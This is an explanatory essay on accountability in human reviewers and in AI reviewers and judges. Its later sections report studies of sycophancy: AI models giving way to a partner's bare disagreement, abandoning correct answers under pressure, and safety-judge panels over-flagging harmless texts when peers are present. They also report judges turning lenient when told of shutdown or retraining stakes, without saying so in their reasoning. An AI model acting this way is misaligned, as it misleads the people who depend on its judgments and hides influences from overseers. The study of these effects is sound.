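Irrelevant evidence is a better test because the direction of the error is known. In the experiment about Robert's grades, accountability made students much more prone to the dilution effect. Hoffman and Patton (1997), in *Accountability, the dilution effect, and conservatism in auditors' fraud judgments*, tested auditors who were assessing the risk that a company's managers were committing fraud. According to Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier (2017), in *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, irrelevant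 facts weakened those auditors' judgments whether or not they were accountable. Steven Glover found the same in a separate 1997 experiment, although time pressure reduced the effect, perhaps because hurried auditors skip irrelevant details.

Auditors make the error too, but accountability didn't make it worse. The students may have trusted the experimenter to mention only relevant facts. Eilifsen and colleagues doubt that auditors do this, since they sort relevant from irrelevant evidence every working day. Yet irrelevant evidence weakened the auditors' judgments as well. However, Favere-Marchesi and Pincus (2006), in *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence*, found that accountability did affect how often dilution occurred and how strong it was among internal auditors, who work for the company they examine.

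Experience seems to help. A 1999 study that Eilifsen and colleagues cite found audit managers and partners less prone to dilution than the senior auditors who work under them. Rewording the question also helps. In Eilifsen and colleagues' own two experiments, some auditors worked with frequencies, such as how many companies out of a given number commit fraud, and others with probabilities. Irrelevant facts affected the first group's judgments less, especially when the facts were flattering to the client. This matters because a dishonest manager at the client is likely to supply plenty of flattering facts. The manager with the supplier's padded bid might do more good by rewording the question on the form than by announcing a meeting.

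### Scientific referees

Scientific journals ask outside experts, called referees, to advise the editor on whether to publish a paper. At most medical and biological journals, the referees know who wrote the paper but the authors don't know who refereed it. Critics have long hoped that referees would take more care if they had to sign their reports, and the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) ran randomised trials to test this.

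In *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* (1999), van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues sent each paper to two referees and decided at random whether the paper's authors would learn each referee's name. Two editors, who did not know which referees had been promised anonymity, rated the reports independently. Naming referees had no important effect on the quality of their reports, their advice about publication or the time they took, but it made them significantly more likely to decline to review.

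The trial was large enough for this result to be informative. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in quality that reached no further than 0.19 points from zero, or about 0.27 standard deviations. The effect of an unknown partner on the complexity of students' thoughts was about three times that size, though complexity is not the same as quality. The systematic review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that the trial began with 125 papers and ended with 113, and rates the risk of bias from the missing papers as high.

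The BMJ adopted signed reviewing in 1999. In a later trial, van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010), *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers*, told some referees that their signed reports might also appear on the journal's website. The public is close to an unknown audience, since a referee can't know what every reader will think of the paper. The analysis included 471 of the trial's 558 papers. According to the European Association of Science Editors' summary, *Open peer review* (2011), the prospect of publication had no important effect on review quality, but it may have reduced the number of referees willing to take part and increased the time taken by those who did. The BMJ kept the policy anyway, on ethical grounds.

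These trials did not test whether an unknown audience improves judgment, because neither compared accountable referees with unaccountable ones. Referees who stayed anonymous to the authors in 1999 still sent their reports to an editor who knew their names. They usually had no idea what the editor thought of the paper, so they already had an unknown audience. The 1999 trial added the authors, and the 2010 trial added the public to a process in which the authors already knew the referees' names. The trials show that a further audience brought little benefit and some drawbacks.

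Authors are not an unknown audience either, because referees know that every author wants the paper accepted. A referee who conforms would therefore be more lenient. The 1999 trial found no sign of this, but in a randomised trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, Elizabeth Walsh and colleagues found that referees who signed were more likely to recommend publication. The signed reports were also better, by 5.5 per cent according to *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*, which adds that 245 of 322 referees agreed to sign. It also reports that reviews were 5 per cent better at a journal with signed reports than at one without, although this comparison was not randomised and the two journals cover different subjects. In both the trial and the journal comparison, signed reports scored higher for their comments on methods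 and for being constructive.

*The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of research on open practices, finds that signed reviewing has neutral to positive effects on quality. Some of the positive evidence is weak. For example, signed reports at the publisher MDPI were 15 per cent longer than unsigned ones, but referees there choose whether to sign, and those who do may simply write more.

Referees' refusals to review may depend more on whether they are named than on whether their reports are published. Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior*, examined five Elsevier journals that began publishing referees' reports, with 9,220 submissions and 18,525 reviews between 2010 and 2017. Publishing the reports, which referees could leave unsigned, did not significantly reduce their willingness to review. Because the study compares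 periods before and during the change, other changes over time may have affected the result.

### Advertising staff and performance raters

Auditors and referees share a professional standard with the people who review them, but in a business that employs several professions, accountability can push people in opposite directions. *Do the Right Thing* shows how in an experiment with advertising agencies. Staff first gave their private opinions of 12 advertisements, then saw research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. The experimenter varied how informative the research was and whether staff expected to be held to account for their predictions.

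Accountability led the account managers and researchers to give more weight to the data, but it led the creative staff to give the data less weight than their unaccountable colleagues did. Nobody had told either group which answer to give, so each relied on the way of deciding that its own department respects. For the account managers and researchers this was analysis, and for the creative staff it was empathy and personal judgment. The experimenter calls this "policy bolstering". So people can conform to an audience without knowing its view on the question, if they know how it likes people to reason.

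Accountability also helped staff use the research well. Accountable staff paid close attention to it, and relied more on their own judgment when the research was uninformative. But accountability also made people more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate. Tetlock and Kim had found that accountability improved calibration among students judging personalities. That improvement may not carry over to offices, though, where people are expected to sound sure.

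Managers who rate their staff are also reviewers. In *The social context of accountability*, a Virginia Tech thesis, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. They were not professional raters, but the study is relevant because it tests accountability to an unknown audience outside Tetlock's laboratory. Some raters expected feedback on their justifications, and some expected a reward if their ratings were close to the interviewer's true scores. Half also learned that the supervisor had rated the interviewer poorly.

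Accountable raters who knew the supervisor's view showed the familiar conformity by giving lower ratings, and this made their ratings less accurate on average. The thesis had predicted that accountable raters who did not know the supervisor's view would think in more complex ways, but they did not, so the study did not find the central effect. It is unclear from the abstract whether the raters had enough to think about, and rating an interviewer is less contentious than capital punishment. Still, the result weakens a claim that already depended on two experiments by the same researcher.

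However, raters who expected both the feedback and the reward thought just as hard whether or not they knew the supervisor's view. The thesis had not predicted this result, so it needs to be replicated. Quinn and Schlenker's participants also resisted a known opinion when they were accountable and wanted to be accurate.

### Why experienced reviewers may respond differently

Accountability experiments usually compare people who expect to be questioned about their judgments with people who don't, but the second group is hard to create among professionals. *Predecisional distortion of information by auditors and salespersons* (2000) reports an experiment on people's habit of reading new information as support for whichever option they already favor. Auditors did this less than salespeople. Holding people accountable reduced the habit somewhat among the salespeople and not at all among the auditors,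 who seemed to act as if someone would always check their work. If that is right, auditors in the "unaccountable" group already felt accountable, so the experiment had no unaccountable auditors to compare with the others.

If professionals are already accountable, that could explain why accountability made no difference to dilution in Hoffman and Patton's study, and why adding another audience had little effect on the BMJ's referees. The explanation is also convenient, because any null result among professionals can be taken as evidence that they are already accountable. The comparison with salespeople gives it some independent support. A better test would be to follow trainee auditors through their first years and see whether the effect of an announced review fades.

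Professional reviewers also know more about their audience than the participants in most experiments do. Duh and colleagues point out that the studies in which accountability improved auditors' work or made them more cautious almost all kept the reviewer's preferences unknown, while real auditors work beside their reviewers and learn what they like by watching and talking to them. The studies with known preferences therefore match the workplace best, and most of them found that participants conformed to those preferences.

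Working together for years may also protect people from simply agreeing with a reviewer. An auditor who agreed with a trusting partner about a client that later collapsed has to live with that mistake, whereas a student in an experiment never finds out whether she was wrong. However, *The Effect of Process Accountability on the Evaluation of Audit Evidence* (2010) reports that audit firms' reviews hold auditors accountable for outcomes rather than process. Most audits never produce a visible outcome that would prove an auditor wrong. Unlike the forecasters in the tournament, auditors usually learn only that the manager accepted their work.

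Auditors also answer to several parties at once, including managers, clients, investors and regulators. Bagley describes two studies in which the client's pressure for a low fee influenced auditors' planning decisions but the partner's preference did not. A firm may therefore believe that its internal review sets the standard when the client actually sets it.

In Bagley's own experiment, 136 auditors answered to nobody, to one reviewer, or to several parties. Those who answered to several were more anxious about being evaluated. Those with one reviewer were no more anxious than those with none, which again suggests that auditors are used to a single review. Contrary to Bagley's prediction, the anxiety did not worsen performance on the harder of two tasks.

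### Checking a machine's advice

Some reviewers now check a machine's output instead of a colleague's work, and the risk is that they stop checking. Researchers call this automation bias. A person may either miss a problem because the machine did not flag it or follow the machine's advice even though better evidence contradicts it.

In 2000 Linda Skitka, who had worked with Tetlock on the 1989 experiment, published a study with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick on whether accountability reduces these errors. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds than participants who did not. The first kind came from lapses of attention, the sort of fault that accountability has corrected in other experiments. The second came partly from failing to consider other information and partly from believing that the machine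 had better judgment. It is less clear that accountability would correct that belief, since "the computer said so" can sound like a good reason.

Professionals again responded differently. Two years earlier, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had put airline pilots in simulated flights in which the automated systems sometimes went wrong. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. The experimenters found this link only by looking through the data afterwards, and a careful temperament might explain both the feeling and the checking. Still, the link fits the idea that professionals bring their own sense of accountability to their work, some more than others.

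The warning systems in those studies reported a fault or recommended an action. A language model also gives reasons, so a person reviewing its work can justify her decision with reasons she didn't think of herself. Her employer's view of the system may matter as much as the system's output. If her manager chose the system and praises it, she knows what her audience thinks, and the experiments on auditors suggest that she will examine less evidence and look mostly at what the system flags. A manager who wants the system's errors found should hold her accountable for the accuracy of the final work and say nothing about the system until she has finished.

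## Do AI reviewers shift toward views they are told about?

Many of the auditors in these experiments moved toward a reviewer's opinion once they knew it. The counterpart in language models is sycophancy, though it need not come from a wish for approval. Whatever the cause, an experiment can measure the shift by collecting the same judgment twice, first without the other person's view and then with it. Duh and colleagues did this with human auditors, and a recent experiment does it with language models playing the auditor.

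### A model in the auditor's chair

Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, had language models play a senior associate checking one figure in the accounts of a fictional manufacturer. The figure was a reserve, the sum a company sets aside for losses it expects, such as bills that customers won't pay. In one case the company had recorded $850,000, while the audit team expected about $1.95 million based on the previous year's rates. Each model read the figures, the team's expectation and management's explanation for the gap, then gave its own estimate and a short reason. In half of the trials, the material also included three documents that supported the explanation.

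A second message said that someone had reviewed the estimate and thought it too high or too low. It gave no other information and asked the model to reconsider. The critic was the partner in charge of the audit, a fellow senior associate, a reviewer from another audit firm or the client's finance chief. In a control condition, the message only thanked the model and asked it to confirm or revise its answer before the file closed. Wang ran six cases on twelve combinations of model and amount of reasoning, and analysed 9,050 second answers.

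In their first answers, the models responded sensibly to evidence. When they had only management's word, their estimates were at or fairly near the audit team's figure in every setting. When they had the documents, their estimates moved reliably toward management's figure in all but one setting, and in most by 20 to 70 per cent of the gap. The second message tested whether they would also change their estimates in response to an opinion.

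The table shows the average change in six of the settings, on a scale where management's figure is 0 and the middle of the audit team's expected range is 100. A plus sign means a larger reserve, further from what management wanted.

| Model | Partner: "too high" | Partner: "too low" | Colleague: "too high" | Colleague: "too low" | Finance chief: "too high" | Finance chief: "too low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
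| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol (low effort) | 0 | +14 | 0 | +11 | 0 | +3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 | +10 | −4 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 | +30 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 | +30 | −14 | +13 | −12 | +4 |
| Gemma 4 31B (with reasoning) | −59 | +77 | −18 | +50 | +3 | +71 |

The partner's bare disagreement moved estimates reliably more than the control message did in nine of the twelve settings. The fellow associate's and the outside reviewer's each did so in seven, though the associate's result is less certain because its count falls to three after a correction for the number of tests. The finance chief had much less influence. When he called the estimate too high, the GPT-6, Opus and Sonnet settings never lowered it. Haiku lowered it in about a third of trials and the two Qwen settings in about a quarter.

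A finance chief gains from a smaller reserve because it makes the company's profit look larger. Wang added the reviewer from another firm to test whether models defer to their own firm or to anyone without an interest in the answer. The outsider did not move the estimate reliably less than the colleague in any setting, which favours the second explanation. When the finance chief called the reserve too low, Gemma with reasoning accepted even his opinion in every trial. Wang interprets this as a readiness to accept any push toward caution, but it could also be reasonable, since a finance chief who asks for a larger reserve is arguing against his own interest.

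The GPT-6 models and Opus almost never lowered an estimate, but they sometimes raised one that somebody had called too low. Sonnet, Haiku, Gemma and Qwen with reasoning moved both ways. Raising an estimate is the cautious direction for an auditor, but it can also undo the effect of evidence. The upward moves seldom went past the audit team's expectation, and the GPT-6 models' estimates were already at that level when they had no documents. Much of the movement therefore probably came from trials in which the model had read the documents and lowered its estimate in management's favor. GPT-6 Sol's estimates with documents averaged 71 at low reasoning effort. When the partner called the estimate too low, the model's average over all trials rose by 14 points. If only the trials with documents moved, their average rose to about 99, roughly what it was without documents. There is no way to tell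 whether 71 or 99 was the better estimate, but an opinion given without reasons would have cancelled the effect of the documents.

The models' written reasons gave little sign of this shift. When a model revised its estimate, it usually recalculated it from the case materials and mentioned the challenger in only a minority of cases. A partner who objects to a model's estimate and then reads a new calculation that agrees with her could easily take it for independent support. Wilks's results suggest that supervisors make this mistake with subordinates. Two models that review each other's work could also come to agree through deference, and the record would show only that they agreed.

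Wang also tried hints of a reward. In one, the partner mentioned that the model was the front runner for promotion. In the other, the finance chief said that the company would soon be recruiting and had been impressed. Neither hint made the models give way more. Compared with a message of similar length about meeting times, the hints reduced movement by 5.8 points on average, and the share of trials in which the model referred the matter upward rose by 41 percentage points. In nearly all the reasons they gave after the job hint, the GPT-6 and Claude models treated it as a threat to independence, except for GPT-6 Luna and Haiku, which did so in about 60 per cent. The reduction in movement is harder to interpret, because both hints contained praise, and an earlier message that only praised the file had also made the models move less.

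### How far the comparison with people goes

People who have taken a position tend to defend it when they expect a critic, a pattern seen in the defensive bolstering of the 1989 experiment. These models had also taken a position, but many gave it up because somebody disagreed. Sonnet raised its estimate in every trial where the partner called it too low, and lowered it in three quarters of the trials where the partner called it too high.

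That contrast is weaker than it looks. The students in 1989 wrote down their thoughts after rating the policies, but no partner had objected to their ratings. Duh and colleagues ran the human study most like Wang's, and their auditors also moved toward the reviewer's view when the case was ambiguous. The size of a reserve is similarly ambiguous, so human auditors might have behaved much like Sonnet. A model's first answer may also commit it to very little, because it is text in the prompt and no reputation depends on it.

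Auditors and the models differed most clearly in how they responded to the client. In the experiment by Buchman, Tetlock and Reed, auditors gave the client the opinion it wanted, while in most of Wang's settings the models did not follow the finance chief's wish for a lower figure. The profession's independence rules list clients and job offers as threats but contain no comparable warning about a colleague with an opinion. The models may have learned to resist the pressures covered by these written rules but not those the rules omit.

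Wang did not test human auditors on the same materials, so any comparison with people is between different kinds of experiment. The cases also have no correct estimate, so moving toward the partner's view might be an improvement. It is suspicious only because there was no new reason to move. All the cases concern one invented client. In the two Qwen settings, estimates changed in over 40 per cent of trials after the control message alone, so those results provide little evidence about social pressure.

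Each critic also objected only once, whereas people who want agreement often repeat themselves. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) analysed 300 conversations in which a simulated user held a fixed opinion. The share of verdicts that matched the user's opinion rose turn by turn, from 22 to 71 per cent under direct probing and from 41 to 78 per cent under indirect probing. A model that resists one message from a finance chief might therefore give in by the fifth. However, those conversations were about contested topics, and a model in an auditor's role may be harder to sway.

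### When a changed answer is a worse answer

In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) tested whether giving way does harm, using 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law that had known answers. Each question came with an excerpt meant to settle it. Five models answered every question, and Tang and Lin then continued separately from each first answer with three different prompts. One only asked the model to reconsider. Another added that a different AI assistant had given the opposite answer, and a third described that assistant as a specialist in the field. In this main test, the prompts included no reasons for the opposite answer.

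After the specialist disagreed, all five models became less accurate, by between 1.9 and 16.1 percentage points. Each model reversed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, so the revisions were somewhat selective. Accuracy still fell because the models had started with far more right answers than wrong ones.

Tang and Lin derive how selective a model has to be. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *h* the share of right answers that the model reverses, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it reverses. On a yes-or-no question, reversing a wrong answer makes it right, so the change in accuracy is

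(1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*

This is positive only if *b*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). For a model that starts at 90 per cent accuracy, *a*/(1 − *a*) is 0.9/0.1, or nine. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. If the model reverses 5 per cent of the right answers, it loses 45, and it must reverse 45 per cent of the wrong ones to make up for them.

The table applies this to the specialist's disagreement. The required ratio comes from each model's accuracy on its first answers. Claude Opus 4.8 took a later test with 250 questions and a somewhat different prompt.

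| Model | First answers right (%) | Right answers reversed (%) | Wrong answers reversed (%) | Ratio | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0 | 16.9 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 23.3 | 26.1 | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7 | 10.2 | 22.6 | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 | 15.5 | 62.0 | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
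| Mistral 7B | 87.7 | 11.4 | 65.6 | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2 | 1.4 | 14.8 | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 |

Opus 4.8 is the only model that passed, mainly because it rarely changed its answers. It reversed seven of 249, three of them wrongly. Three other recent models took the same shorter test. GPT-5.6-terra lost 8.8 points, Grok 4.5 lost 4.8, and Gemini 3.6 Flash lost 2.7.

The specialist's title accounts for only some of the reversals. Claude Sonnet 4 reversed 22.0 per cent of its right answers when an anonymous assistant disagreed, almost as many as for the specialist. The title had a larger effect on GPT-4o-mini, which reversed 10.0 per cent for the assistant and 16.9 per cent for the specialist. When both sources gave word-for-word the same argument, the title raised reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points in three models, and by an average of 2.0 points in the four recent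 ones. The models also responded to doubts about the source. In a separate set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4's reversals fell from 7.8 to 1.4 per cent when Tang and Lin added that the specialist might be wrong.

In this experiment the assistant contradicted every answer, right or wrong, so its disagreement carried no information. A colleague in an office objects more often when an answer is wrong. Suppose a model and a human reviewer are each right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. They will disagree on 18 questions in 100, and the model will be right on nine of those. Among the disputed questions *a* is then 0.5 and the ratio needed is one, so the model would gain accuracy if it reversed its wrong answers even slightly more often than its right ones. The ratio of nine applies when right and wrong answers are equally likely to be criticised, as they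 may be if a manager habitually questions whatever she is shown.

The disagreeing assistant was also an adviser rather than an audience, because the model would not have to justify its answer to that assistant later. Wang's partner is closer to an audience, but Wang's cases have no answer key, so they can't be used to measure accuracy. Neither experiment shows how accurate a model is when it must justify its answer to someone whose opinion it knows.

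As a remedy, Tang and Lin instructed models to revise an answer only if the excerpt itself supported the change. When the specialist gave no reasons, this cut the number of right answers that three models abandoned from 171 to 76, while the number of wrong answers they corrected went from 39 to 45. The instruction helped much less when the specialist offered an argument. Claude Sonnet 4 then moved to a wrong answer in 20.2 per cent of cases instead of 24.7, and the four recent models showed no reliable change. Wang proposes a similar rule for auditing, that a challenge without evidence should count as a request for evidence, but has not tested it.

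### Where the opinion appears

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that most of the models it tested were more likely to accept a rival answer when a user raised it in reply to their own than when they judged the two side by side. A person who had already committed to an answer might be expected to do the reverse. The experiment used multiple-choice questions on which two models had reached different answers by different reasoning. In one version, a model gave its answer and then saw the other answer, with its full reasoning, as the user's next message. In the other version, the model saw both answers together and had to choose the more accurate.

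Seven of the eight models adopted the rival answer more often when it arrived as a reply, though not every difference was statistically reliable. GPT-4o-mini did so less often. GPT-4.1 adopted the rival answer in 36.2 per cent of cases after a reply, against 26.5 per cent in the comparison. Llama 4 Maverick gave up 49.6 per cent of its right answers after a reply and 25.7 per cent in the comparison. The reply in this test did not include the words "I think", and only asked the model to assess some reasoning. The difference may therefore come partly from the models giving more weight to the latest message, and only partly from a tendency to agree with the user.

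The models switched answers in 84.5 per cent of cases on average when the user wrote only that the answer should be C, compared with 56.1 per cent when the user gave full reasoning. But the blunt reply led to worse switches. The models gave up wrong answers more often than right ones by 24.6 points in the side-by-side comparison, 21.1 after a reasoned reply and 17.1 after the blunt one. The test was designed so that about half of their first answers were right, which is when revision can most easily help. Kim and Khashabi suggest that a user who wants a model to correct itself should open a new session and ask it to compare the answers. For an AI reviewer, a manager's objection should therefore probably go into a fresh comparison, without her name on it.

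In both of these experiments the model had answered before anyone disagreed. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), the other opinions came first, as the partner's did in Wilks's study. Twelve models with public weights answered questions after seeing the same wrong answer from seven other participants. They adopted it in 13.3 per cent of cases, although they had answered differently alone. The rate was 16.7 per cent when the seven belonged to the model's own group and 7.6 per cent when they belonged to another group, even if the groups were only called Blue and Green. The rate for people in the classic study that inspired the design was 32 per cent, but the tasks differ.

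When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step before answering, conformity without group labels fell by half, to 6.7 per cent. In 1989, students who wrote down their thoughts before rating a policy conformed more than students who rated it straight away. The difference may come from the type of question. Soffer and colleagues used problems with one correct answer, which reasoning can find, whereas thinking about capital punishment can supply reasons for agreeing with whatever view the audience holds.

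### Keeping the user's opinion out

If knowing an opinion pulls a model toward it, an obvious precaution is to withhold the opinion. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users advise one another to do this by asking neutral questions that don't hint at the answer they want.

It is hard to choose a neutral question, so a score that subtracts a model's "neutral" answer depends on an arbitrary choice of words. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) studied how 106 models respond when a user adds a tag such as "right?" to an opinion. Measured against one neutral question, the models mostly seemed to resist the tag, but against another wording they looked balanced. They agreed with the same preference when the user stated it without a tag, and agreed more when the user sounded unsure. Wang's design largely avoids this problem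 because it can compare two critics who use the same sentence.

Models can also avoid taking a side. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares what models tell the writer of a post with their independent evaluations of the same post. Often the models avoided agreeing or disagreeing by discussing only the least disputed part of the post, restating the opinion and adding that the issue is complex, or turning to the writer's feelings. This resembles the hedging that Tetlock and colleagues worried about. A review form that requires a verdict or a number, as Wang's did, makes such evasion harder.

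A low sycophancy score is not enough to make a model a good reviewer. *Pander Score* (2026) warns that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could do well on a test of deference and still fail to respond to new information. Suttle and Lillis (2026) make the same point about AI models that act as judges in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. A judge has to be open to persuasion to give the parties a hearing, but must still decide the case rather than always follow the better advocate.

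Some of these experiments include a condition in which the model has to think again without learning what anyone believes, which is the closest they come to an unknown audience. Wang's control message left the estimates of ten settings almost unchanged. Tang and Lin's request to reconsider led the five main models to reverse between 3 and 13 per cent of their answers. Their published rates imply that the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of 0.2. Asking these models to think again did not, by itself, make their answers noticeably more accurate. But neither prompt mentioned a person who would question the answer, which is what made the difference for students.

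In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six models with public weights judge whether a text was harmful, first alone and then after a message that listed six peers. The peers either all abstained or all gave the wrong answer. The models wrongly flagged 36.4 per cent of harmless texts when judging alone, 56.5 per cent when the peers abstained, and 87.5 per cent when the peers called the text harmful.

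The models thus became more suspicious when peers who had expressed no opinion were present. Turner's auditors likewise treated a reviewer with no stated concern as a sceptic. In both cases, the cautious answer may have seemed the safest one for the role. When the peers in Hu and Qu's study did take a side, the models followed 75.3 per cent of pushes toward "harmful" but only 16.8 per cent of pushes toward "safe".

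The extra alarms that the models raised with silent peers were errors, so being told about the peers did not improve judgment on these texts. But the models were also judging each text for a second time, so the effect of the peers can't be separated from the effect of judging again. The six models are also small and fairly old, and they did not have to justify their judgments to the peers.

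## Can a prompt give an AI reviewer an unknown audience?

A manager who asks a language model to review a supplier's bid can say in the prompt that someone will ask the model to justify its verdict, without saying what that person thinks of the bid. A human reviewer told this would probably look harder for objections, but a model may not, because it lacks some of what makes people respond that way.

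### What could carry over

In the social contingency model, people look for objections because they want approval and have no easier way to get it. A language model usually starts each session with no record of earlier ones, so its reviews can't improve or damage its reputation. A person who expects questions can also decide to think for longer, whereas a model's operator limits how much it can reason before it answers. Mentioning a questioner in the prompt might change how much of that allowance the model uses, but it can't raise the limit.

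The questioner may also not exist. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, adopt a definition of accountability that requires a body that can question those responsible, judge them and demand a correction. A log of what a system did can be evidence for such a body but can't replace it. They examined 63 public papers and documents, mostly about AI systems that act for a user. Of these, 37 clearly showed how the system kept traces of its actions, 4 showed an independent check on the result, and 1 showed a way for people to challenge it. On this definition, a sentence in a prompt doesn't make a model accountable unless somebody will question it. The psychologists' definition is weaker, because it requires only that the person making the judgment expects to be questioned. It is unclear whether a model can expect anything, but its output might change as if it did.

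The change would probably come from the models' training text. Much of it was written by people who had to justify themselves, such as auditors, judges and scientists replying to referees, and they often raise an objection and then answer it. A prompt that describes an unknown questioner might make the model more likely to write this way, and the model might find real problems in the bid as it does so.

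Some evidence suggests that models can reproduce how people behave in experiments. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had models simulate the participants in four classic studies. The more recent models reproduced the main findings of three, including Stanley Milgram's experiment on obedience. In the fourth, on how well a crowd's guesses average out, some models answered more accurately than people. These studies are famous, though, so the models may have learnt the results from textbooks. A model reviewing a bid is also not asked to imitate a participant in an experiment.

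### Three hypotheses

The *evocation hypothesis* is that mentioning an unknown questioner in the prompt evokes the careful reasoning people use when they expect questions. If so, the model, like people, should look for objections when it reasons before reaching a verdict, but merely defend its verdict when it gives the verdict first.

The *instruction hypothesis* is that the sentence helps only because it implies that the model should check its work. If so, the manager could leave out the questioner and get the same benefit by writing "look for errors in this bid and list the objections to your verdict".

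The *no-effect hypothesis* is that the sentence doesn't change the accuracy of the verdict when the amount of reasoning is the same. The model might still use more phrases like "one might object", which could make a review look more careful to the manager without making its verdict more accurate.

Researchers don't seem to have published an experiment in which they told a language model that it must justify its verdict to someone whose views it doesn't know, then compared the verdict with a known answer. In the closest studies, they added sentences about consequences, observers or checking to the prompt.

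### Telling a judge what will follow from its verdict

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, collected 1,520 answers to questions from three standard test sets, two about safety and one about general quality. The answers included safe ones, subtly harmful or flawed ones, refusals and openly harmful ones. Three models judged every answer safe or unsafe under four system prompts, the text that an operator places before the conversation, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The plain prompt said only that the judge was a helpful AI assistant. The other three added, respectively, that models with low scores would be retrained, that models with low safety scores would be permanently shut down, and that models with high safety scores would be released to millions of users.

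The judges became more lenient. In the most striking case, a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1 per cent of the subtly harmful answers in one safety set with the plain prompt, but 23.3 per cent when told that high scores would lead to wide release. Gupta and colleagues had expected that prompt to make judges stricter. The typical effect was much smaller, with each judge flagging 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points fewer answers under each added text, averaged over the two safety sets.

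Some of this leniency was an improvement, because the judges also raised fewer false alarms. With the plain prompt, the reasoning model flagged 9.4 per cent of the safe answers in the same set, 23.7 points below its rate for subtly harmful answers. With the prompt about wide release, this gap shrank to 15.2 points, so the judge had become worse at telling the two apart. The same prompt mostly made another judge, Qwen2.5, more lenient toward both kinds of answer, and its gap fell only from 28.7 to 27.4 points.

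The experiment is a poor guide to accountability because the consequences fell on the model being judged. Nothing would happen to the judge, and nobody was going to question its verdict. If the added text gave the judge a reason to do anything, it was to be lenient toward another model. Similarly, a person who learns that a colleague will lose his job if she gives him a bad report may well soften the report without thinking any harder about it.

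It is also unclear whether the consequences caused the change. The plain prompt didn't mention an evaluation, while each of the others opened with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and described an official assessment. Gupta and colleagues didn't test an added text of the same length that mentioned no consequences. All three additions moved verdicts in the same direction, even the one the researchers expected to do the reverse, so something the three had in common may have caused the change.

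Their statistical test overstates how consistent the leniency was. They counted 72 combinations of judge, answer type, prompt and safety set, and reported that the share of unsafe verdicts fell or stayed the same in 58 of them, but an unchanged share is not leniency. In their published tables, the share fell in 46 combinations, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16. Falls still outnumber rises by far more than chance would explain if the combinations were independent, but they aren't. A single run with the plain prompt served as the comparison for all three additions, so an unusually strict run would have produced three falls. The test also leaves out the general-quality questions, where the results were more mixed. On those, DeepSeek-V3 flagged up to 12.5 points fewer of the flawed answers but up to 11.3 points more of the refusals.

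Repeating the plain prompt would have shown how much verdicts vary when the prompt stays the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6 per cent of the verdicts differed from the model's own majority verdict. Gupta and colleagues' judges were probably more consistent, because Yagubyan's models were choosing between two good answers and used a setting that allows more randomness. But if the reasoning model had been as inconsistent on the 150 subtly harmful answers, two runs with identical prompts would typically have differed by about three points. Variation of that size could account for the average drops, but it is unlikely to account for the drop of 9.8 points.

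Gupta and colleagues also report that the reasoning model never mentioned the consequences in its written reasoning, which would make the bias impossible to catch by reading it. They searched for a list of words and phrases, so they could have missed paraphrases. But the list included "consequence" and "production", and a model deciding whether thousands of answers are harmful would surely use one of these words sometimes, if only to discuss the consequences of mixing two chemicals. Finding no matches may mean that the search didn't work. Their table for this judge also lists about 3,460 pairs of verdicts, although they say that the search covered 4,560. The claim may still be true, since the models in Wang's audit experiment seldom mentioned the person whose opinion had swayed them, but this evidence is weak.

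All three judges were old by the time the study appeared, and newer ones may be more consistent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares how often eight judges change their verdict when the same two answers appear in the opposite order. The more accurate judges changed theirs less often, but one recent model, MiniMax-M2.7, still changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts.

### Telling a model that someone is watching

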